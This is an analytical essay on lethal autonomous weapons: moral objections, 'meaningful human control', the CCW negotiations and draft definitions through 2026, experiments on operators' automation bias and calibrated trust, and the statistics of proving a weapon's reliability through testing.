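The moral objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody considers the particular person before the weapon kills them. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for the British group Article 36, describes a process in which sensors collect data, software analyses it, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions are met. If the target is a person, that person dies because a set of measurements matched a pattern. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation" and also warns that such weapons could reinforce racial bias.

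One reply is that an artillery shell doesn't consider the people it kills either. Opponents of autonomous weapons answer that the gun's crew, or an observer, decided to fire at that place at that moment. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against an enemy trench for five minutes has made a very similar decision. The two cases differ clearly only when the weapon searches a wide area for people no one knew were there.

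A harder objection comes from Arkin's hope that machines will one day make fewer errors than soldiers. Keeping to the red line would then mean accepting some civilian deaths that a machine would have avoided. A person can consistently accept this, since most people also reject some methods of war that might save lives overall. But those deaths still matter, and a government that rejects the red line because of them isn't necessarily being callous.

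The objection also doesn't explain why the ICRC would draw the line at weapons that target people directly. A tank has a crew, and an autonomous weapon that destroys the tank kills them without anyone having considered them. The ICRC's line has stronger practical grounds, because a tank is nearly always a lawful target and looks unlike anything in civilian life, whereas a person with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or a prisoner who has just picked it up to hand it over.

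### What meaningful human control would require

Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase is vague, but the proposals based on it have become fairly concrete. Moyes's paper offers a useful way to picture them. After a person activates the weapon, it operates without human involvement inside an "envelope" of time and space until it strikes. The larger the envelope, the less anyone can know in advance what the weapon will encounter.

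A commander's control over a loitering munition that hunts for military radars depends on how large an area it searches and for how long. If it searches within a radius of 2 kilometres for 15 minutes, it covers about 13 square kilometres, and the commander can look over the whole area with a reconnaissance drone just before launch. If it searches within a radius of 20 kilometres for six hours, the area is 100 times larger and the time 24 times longer, so the commander is relying mostly on the weapon's ability to recognise a radar.

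The idea of such limits was not new in 2025. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the expert group had concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The December 2025 draft added detail. Under it, the commander of the radar-hunting munition should:

- restrict it to military objects inside a defined perimeter
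- limit how long it operates and how many attacks it can make by itself
- make sure that it cannot significantly change its mission without a person's involvement, for example by learning during the flight
- be able to deactivate it in time, or fit it with a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself

The people in charge should also understand, from realistic tests and training, what the munition can do and its likely effects. For example, they would need to know how often it mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one.

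The last item in the list falls short of the ICRC's 2021 request for a person who could intervene. A munition that nobody can call back would satisfy the draft if it destroyed itself after 15 minutes. The draft also says only that states "should" take these steps. Its outright prohibitions mostly restate existing law. They cover attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot comply with that law, and weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

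Some participants wanted stricter rules. At a consultation in January 2026, one delegation called for a ban on unpredictable systems and on any that do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks. By contrast, Türkiye's delegate said in a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript of 4 September that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

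### How governments word the standard

Governments and alliances describe the human role in different words, and only some use the phrase "meaningful human control". The table gives the British, NATO and 42-state wordings as The Cove reports them, along with the phrase in the December draft.

| Source | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Internal rules for British defence |
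| UK, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* | "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement" | National policy |
| NATO, principles for AI (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; "clear human responsibility shall apply" | Principles for its members |
| 42 states, joint statement (September 2025) | "meaningful human control" | Position in the UN talks |
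| Expert group's draft (December 2025) | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Draft that binds nobody |

NATO's wording is the least demanding. It covers military AI in general, and an officer could satisfy it by deciding carefully whether to deploy a weapon and accepting responsibility for the result. "Oversight" suggests that someone keeps watching, and "control" suggests that they can also change what happens. This added meaning helps to explain why American diplomats have resisted "control" and prefer "judgment".

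Britain is closer to the 42 states in language than in policy. It uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but its qualification about context leaves commanders to work out how much involvement suits each case. The Cove describes the American, British and NATO formulas as siblings because they all rest on the same law of distinction, proportionality and precautions and differ mainly in procedures, training and records. That describes the law fairly, but the wording still matters in a treaty because a court or a rival government would have to apply it to an actual attack.

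The 42 states that endorsed the phrase also thought they had enough material to launch negotiations and were willing to do so, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. The draft they hoped to build on then moved away from their preferred word, "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event at the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

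### The working definition

A treaty also has to specify which weapons it covers. In June 2026 the expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a working definition, which Sari (2026) quotes in a paper on target selection. It defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without its operator intervening. The version before the group in September used the words "is capable of". The group adopted its report that month, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement of nearly 130 countries as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

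Delegates argued for years over the definition. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, calls the ability to select a target the core of the definition because it separates these weapons from software that only advises people. Yet delegates spent two years on whether to include "identify", at one point dropping it, and gave little attention to what "select" means. They also disputed the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of it. The December draft kept the word but added that a weapon still counts if someone can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

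Conn (2025) doubts that autonomy is the right place to draw the line. As a weapon's parts become more numerous and interconnected, it gets harder to say when the whole has passed from human-controlled to autonomous. Calling a system autonomous also doesn't show whether it is a problem, since few people mind a robot that plans its own path, while many object to one that uses facial recognition to find human targets. The working definition partly meets this criticism because it excludes weapons that only plan their own path. But it still puts a missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts people in the same class, so the rules that follow must distinguish between them.

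The definition and the US directive classify many weapons the same way, but probably not all. The missile in the earlier example can strike a chosen column of tanks or search a district for any tank of one model. On the search mission, it is autonomous under the directive and a LAWS under the UN text. In den Bosch explained on 4 September that a weapon still counts as a LAWS when people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects to attack.

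On the mission against the column, the directive treats the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected that group of tanks. The UN text has a similar sentence about a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. That sentence alone would appear to exclude the missile from the definition, but the chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. On that reading, the missile is a LAWS on both missions because it can still hunt for tanks by itself, even though its crew is not using that ability against the column.

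A government with many such missiles could argue for the narrower reading, and the group left room for later changes to the definition. The broader reading would ease the problem that an inspector can examine a missile but not its crew's orders. It would also bring many ordinary guided weapons under the rules. That might be tolerable, because the rules would mostly require limits that the crew attacking the column has already met.

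### The review conference of November 2026

The September report was weaker than many states had hoped. In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might dilute existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute, but it wanted the report to be the basis for negotiations. The decision on negotiations fell to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

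Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that most participating governments thought the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. It cites Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the plan was to finish by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, and the article openly criticizes the outcome.

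Russia and the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia spent the opening day disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It repeated that existing law already governs these weapons and cited its earlier paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions and, according to NPR, proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. It had argued in its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits that the technology could help spare civilians.

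The text became weaker during the final night. Løvold reports that the proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

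The mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

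The new wording goes slightly further than the old. The group previously had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (quoted in United Nations, 2025), and now it has to draft the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result in 2028, and the mandate does not require the instrument to ban anything.

Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. Governments did this with the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties bind most of the world's states, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could set a standard and put pressure on the states that stayed out, but it would not directly restrain several of the countries building the most advanced weapons.

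### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

American and Chinese leaders also discussed human control that month, outside the UN talks. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his remark in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), and noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

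If Bessent's account is accurate, the two governments share a principle that neither had to accept in Geneva, but it is much looser than the standard the 42 states want. A commander who switches on a weapon and lets it search for targets for six hours has been "involved" in the decision. Without a written agreement, neither government can show that the other promised anything more.

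## Whether operators trust machines to the right degree

Trusting a machine more can make a human-machine team less accurate. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as either rocket launchers or lorries and gets 80 right. An operator checks the labels and overrides 20, correcting 12 errors and introducing 8, so the team gets 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 right. The commander then tells the operator to trust the software more, and the operator makes half as many overrides of each kind. The team now gets 80 + 6 − 4 = 82 right.

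The table compares this operator with some others who use the same software.

| What the operator does | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides as in the example | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| Makes half as many overrides of each kind | 6 | 4 | 82 |
| Overrides 20 labels picked at random | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Corrects as many, spoils fewer | 12 | 2 | 90 |

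Overriding helps as long as more than half of the overrides fall on wrong labels. An operator who corrected 8 labels and spoiled 12 would score 76, and would do better by trusting the software more. But the biggest gain comes from distinguishing wrong labels from correct ones, which is different from trusting the software more or less.

Researchers use "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject it when there is good reason to accept it. The operator in the example may have both, because they left 8 wrong labels in place and changed 8 right ones. Counting how often operators agree with a machine therefore can't show whether they trust it to the right degree, and an experiment also has to record whether the machine was right each time.

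A simple score also gives all errors equal weight, so two operators with the same score could do very different amounts of harm. In an attack, an operator who mistakes a lorry for a launcher may kill its driver, while one who mistakes a launcher for a lorry may leave it able to fire on a town.

### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides striking evidence of overtrust. Participants played a drone operator who had to tell enemies from civilians. They saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for an enemy or an ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its own answer, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

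The robot gave random opinions and disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right. It warned participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but nobody told them that its opinions were random.

In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory changed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers had been right 72 per cent of the time, and after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, 423 people online changed their identification in 67 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. People reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates.

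How a machine presented its advice mattered much less than whether it gave any, although Holbrook and colleagues had expected a humanlike robot to be more persuasive. In their first experiment, the robot's physical presence made no difference. In the second, people changed their minds in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid on a screen, 69 per cent with a talking machine without a human shape, and 65 per cent with a machine that only displayed text.

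This was probably not automation bias in the strict sense, because the participants had little other evidence to go on. The symbol had vanished, and they never learned whether any earlier answer had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Changing their answers would have been sensible if the robot had been that much better, but they were wrong to believe in its ability without any record of its performance.

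The experiments are therefore better evidence of the trust people start with than of what they would do with a machine they had used for a year. Holbrook and colleagues state that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for tests on soldiers and police. The participants did take the task seriously. They were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", and somewhat less likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one.

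### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Michael Horowitz later spoke for the Pentagon on its directive. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

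Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. The results roughly fitted this prediction. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most.

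Someone who changes an answer after good advice has used the algorithm well, and the 20, 25 and 16 per cent figures include both good and bad switches. Many participants also had reason to want help. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, dealt with the first of these problems and added people with military training. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. They were compared with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. This time the researchers counted separately the trials in which a person switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, which happened in 3.9 per cent of the cadets' trials and 9.0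 per cent of the civilians'.

Those percentages look low partly because the totals include trials in which the algorithm was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the description made little difference to the civilians. Since the cadets had only a description to go on, they responded as well-calibrated operators should.

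The paper's other main conclusion is that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but it counts anyone who didn't switch answers as having rejected the advice. The totals behind the percentages, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave any advice at all, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. The 45 per cent figure therefore probably overstates distrust, perhaps by a lot. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

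The comparison between cadets and civilians is stronger but also has weaknesses. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but couldn't establish that West Point's training had caused it.

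### Soldiers who discounted the machine

Other recent experiments with military participants also found little sign of automation bias. The largest is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which researchers rebuilt the interface of an AI system used in real targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

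*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa and one of the researchers, objects that legal and ethical writers have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without having been tested. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

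The objection to untested claims is fair, but comparing two sources can't show whether people trust either one correctly. If officers approved 90 per cent of the strikes proposed by analysts and 80 per cent of those proposed by software, they would count as averse to the software. But if only 60 per cent of the proposals from each source were sound, they would still be approving far too many from both. The Israeli result is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a machine simply because it is a machine, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

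*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that varied whether the machine was right. In it, 81 trainee officers controlled a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, holding a weapon or something harmless such as a phone or camera. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some scenes had correct labels like those of image-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none.

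Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a detectable effect on the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. Optimists and pessimists in the debate assume that soldiers will take the software's output into account, so this result is a problem for both sides.

The study covered only 81 people and fewer than 1,000 decisions, so it could have missed a small effect, and even a small effect matters with weapons. The project's full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

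That condition explains much of the difference between the Australian result and Holbrook's. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger for as long as the scene lasted, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. Confidence also mattered within Holbrook's experiments. In the first, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially been 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it.

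If this is right, operators rely on a machine most when they can't check it. Unfortunately, that is also when armed forces most want the machine. People can spot a rifle at close range in daylight without software, but they need it to interpret an unclear mark on a radar picture or to monitor 40 video feeds at once.

Trust also depends on the kind of judgment the machine is making. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on military ethical dilemmas from either a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot questioned its standing to advise them at all. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Some still thought it useful for information. A person may well accept a machine's count of twelve people in a building but reject its advice on whether to bomb the building, even though the count could largely determine that decision.

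### Measuring pilots' trust in the air

Survey experiments are cheap, but nobody's life depends on the answers. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, came closer to real conditions with Air Combat Evolution, a programme on AI for dogfighting, or close combat between fighter aircraft. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes the programme's purpose as preparing for pilots who command drones from the cockpit and act more like team captains than pilots. Such a pilot has to leave some of the flying to software while thinking about the wider battle.

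The programme needed to measure a pilot's trust in the software during flight, because pilots can't usefully be questioned in the middle of a dogfight and a questionnaire after landing depends on memory. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory therefore fitted an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilot's bodily responses. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI produced control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. The researchers tracked where the evaluating pilot's head pointed and considered borrowing a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled between human takeovers.

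Highland and Schnell, in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, settled on three indicators:

- how often the pilot disengaged the AI
- how much the pilot cross-checked what it was doing
- how hard the pilot was working mentally

They compared these with conventional questionnaires and described the result as the first real-time measure of its kind in live flight.

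All three indicators record behaviour or effort, from which researchers infer trust. A pilot who rarely checks the AI's flying may trust it, or may be too busy with a radar display to look. None of the indicators shows whether the trust is deserved. Watching the AI a tenth of the time may be enough while it flies well, but far too little if it is descending towards a hillside. Highland and Schnell left it to future work to sort measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust.

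Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of the trust research, had modelled pilots' trust from their physiological data and their use of the system. But it had also not yet compared that trust with what the dogfighting software could actually do, which was the next step.

In a later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell tried to correct pilots' attention as well as measure it. They gave pilots combat tasks to do while the aircraft manoeuvred, with and without a system designed to direct their attention. With the system, the pilots did their tasks better, trusted the AI more and had a lower mental workload. The improvement in the tasks is the more useful finding, because higher trust is only desirable if the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

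This work may help to interpret Col. Helfrich's remark that pilots of the new drone wingmen soon stopped wanting to see every detail. The Air Force could use eye tracking and a record of the drone's errors to check whether the details those pilots stopped looking at mattered.

Methods for routinely measuring whether operators trust machines to the right degree are still new. The Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023, and *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Army laboratory's assignment to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. Suitable test subjects are also scarce. A simulator experiment on faulty drones, described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, had 13 fighter pilots.

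### Showing the machine's reasoning and doubts

An obvious remedy for misplaced trust is to show operators more of what the machine is doing. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a widely used scheme that sorts this information into three levels. The first covers the machine's goal and current action, the second the reasons for that action, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty. A drone following the scheme might display that it is tracking a vehicle as a possible launcher, that it based this on the long tubes on the vehicle's back, and that the identification has a 60 per cent chance of being right because trees hide the cab.

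The experiment with the simulated robotic mule described earlier tested this scheme, and displaying the mule's uncertainty did not raise people's trust any further. This doesn't necessarily count against showing uncertainty, because a good display should raise trust in some cases and lower it in others, which could leave the average unchanged.

If the vehicle-labelling software accurately shows which labels are doubtful, the operator can improve the results while checking fewer vehicles. Suppose it marks 70 of its 100 labels as confident, of which 66 are right, and 30 as doubtful, of which 14 are right. The total is still 80 right. An operator who looks closely only at the doubtful labels might correct 12 of the 16 errors among them and wrongly change 3 of the 14 correct ones. The team then gets 89 right, and the operator has examined 30 vehicles instead of 100.

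Checking just the doubtful labels works only if the errors are among them. If the enemy starts using a kind of lorry that is new to the software, and the software labels every one as a launcher with high confidence, the operator will skip the labels that most need checking. Confidence scores also come from the software, and operators can trust them too much.

Explanations carry a similar risk. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made officers relatively more willing to approve strikes recommended by the machine, which closed the gap between human and machine advice. The abstract also reports that they evaluated the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. The change is an improvement if the extra approvals were for sound strikes, but not if the added detail made officers just as willing to approve unsound ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs get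 people to check the output for themselves, and that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A source photograph beside the machine's label is probably more useful than a paragraph of reasons, because the operator can look at the photograph and disagree with the label. For example, the operator may see that the tubes on the back of a lorry are irrigation pipes.

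### Making operators think, and training them

Another approach is to make operators think for a while before the machine's answer appears, or make them ask for it. Psychologists call these measures "cognitive forcing." Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying this with life-or-death decisions, and cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced overtrust, though the participants were planning healthy meals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists another study that used partial explanations for the same purpose.

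It is uncertain whether cognitive forcing would help operators of weapons, and Holbrook's experiments are a reason for doubt. Participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, which is much of what cognitive forcing requires, yet they still gave way in most disagreements. Thinking first helps when people have something to think about, but it can't restore an image they can no longer see. It also takes time, which an operator may have when planning a strike on a parked vehicle but not when missiles are seconds away from a ship.

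Governments have put more hope in training. Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, under which states should train people well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they don't prove it. Cadets study AI and military decision-making, but they also differ from civilians because the academy selected them, and because they have different skill at the task and different reasons for caring about it. A proper test would randomly assign some cadets to the training and compare them with the rest.

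In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on the algorithm most. This suggests that a little training, such as an hour's introduction, could do harm by making wary recruits too enthusiastic. The survey can't establish this, however, because it compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned.

Training could also include deliberate failures, so that operators see the machine make mistakes before a real one kills somebody. Operators learn not to check a machine that is nearly always right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, indirectly supports this kind of training. It found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

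Operators may overcorrect and trust a machine too little. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a study of whether telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses helps them work with it, notes that people often avoid an algorithm after watching it make a mistake.

So it matters what the operator learns from the failures. An operator who knows only that the software makes mistakes has reason to trust it less everywhere, but one who knows that it mistakes pipes for launch tubes, mostly at harvest time, knows which labels to check. Only this more specific knowledge would raise the team's score as in the last row of the table. Somebody has to find the pattern of failures first, and the pattern may change with the next version of the software.

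### What officers say in surveys

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. They described four kinds of robot, each more independent than the last, and asked whether respondents would deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots.

Only 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the first robot, which a human fully controlled, and 6 per cent with the second, which could perform some preset functions by itself. Support fell to 51.7 per cent for the third, which could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a set area. The fourth could decide independently whether to use force.

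Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority of the cadets would not deploy with the fourth robot, and their conclusion calls it "a significant majority". In their own breakdown, however, the share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9 per cent in the navy, 48.2 per cent in the army and 50 per cent in the air force. Weighted by the size of each group, that is about 47 per cent, just short of a majority. The cadets were certainly uneasy, since many others were unsure and only 13.2 per cent were plainly willing.

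The cadets' reasons were mostly practical. About 86 per cent rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, and 83 per cent safety. Loss of human control came next, at 75.5 per cent, well ahead of accountability, at 59.4 per cent. Galliott and Wyatt also noticed that some cadets balked at descriptions that would fit equipment the Australian forces already use, which suggests that the word "robot" accounted for some of their reluctance.

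In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed more senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In this conjoint experiment, each officer judged imaginary AI systems whose features, such as purpose, precision and oversight, varied at random. By comparing the judgments, a researcher can work out which features raise trust, even if the officers couldn't have named them.

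Officers trusted AI for high-level decisions more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, and when a human kept some control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. International oversight also raised their trust, which is surprising because their government has resisted binding rules in Geneva. Lushenko presents these findings as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The findings show that officers distinguish between kinds of system, but not whether an officer at a screen would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

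Lushenko also reported, in a commentary for the Brookings Institution (2024), that service members were sceptical overall of the merits of human-machine teaming in an imagined war against a country of similar strength. He had already warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve the use of such technologies without trusting them, which he called a serious problem.

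### Why the surveys and the experiments seem to disagree

Officers are wary of machines on paper, yet Holbrook's participants followed a robot that was guessing. Part of the reason for the difference is that Holbrook tested students and members of the public rather than officers. When researchers have put cadets or soldiers through comparable tasks, as at West Point and in Israel and Australia, they have found much less deference.

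The questions were also different. A cadet who refuses to deploy with a robot that can kill by itself is judging a whole class of weapon, and may be thinking about friendly fire, blame or how it would look. A person who accepts a robot's label for one blurred picture is making a much smaller decision. Someone could firmly believe that machines should never choose whom to kill and still approve 40 machine-generated labels in an hour, because none of those approvals feels like letting a machine choose.

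People's reliance on a machine can also differ from their trust in it, as Lee and See warned, and the experiments contain direct evidence of this. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who switched to the robot's answer were 48 per cent confident in their final choice, almost exactly as confident as they had been before the robot answered, so they had followed it without being convinced. At West Point, a person's general beliefs about AI did not predict whether that person would follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues controlled for other differences. An armed force that surveyed its operators' attitudes to AI would have learned little about which of them would follow wrong advice.

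Circumstances also push operators to use machines they say they distrust. Ticking a box marked "unwilling" has no consequences, but overriding a machine in the middle of an operation takes time, and an operator who does so wrongly may have to explain why. Lushenko adds that people in the armed forces take their cue from leaders, so a unit whose commander favours the system may use it whatever its members privately think. Lushenko also describes officers approving technology they distrust, which would be a more open form of what Holbrook's participants did.

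None of these experiments lasted long enough to detect the form of automation bias that Lyell and Coiera's review gives reason to expect. The West Point cadets made ten identifications in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched 12 short films. Neither group was tired or had spent months with a machine that was nearly always right. An operator on a 200th night shift, using software that has not made a noticeable mistake for months, may behave quite differently from a cadet using the machine for the first time. The experiments also did not test language models that can argue back. Even scripted speech made Holbrook's robots slightly more persuasive than text did.

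## Whether reliability can be shown before a weapon is used

Operators can match their trust to a machine's reliability only if somebody has measured it. With a weapon, most of the measuring has to happen before use, because the worst errors kill people. Serious errors may be rare, so testers need a great many trials to find them. An army may also fight in a place unlike any where it ran the trials.

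### How many clean trials are enough

An army might accept a weapon only if it attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 trials. If testers run 100 trials without an error, they have only weak evidence that the weapon meets this limit. A weapon that failed once in 50 trials on average, 20 times the limit, would still get through 100 trials without an error about 13 per cent of the time.

Statisticians deal with this by working out the worst failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible. If the weapon fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

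(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. To bring that bound down to 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
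| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse has at most a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A weapon that does complete them may have a failure rate far lower than 1 in 1,000, so the result doesn't establish that figure as its actual rate.

One failure during the tests raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Engineers will usually want to correct the software after a failure. The earlier trials were then run on a version the army no longer plans to use, so on a strict view the count starts again from zero.

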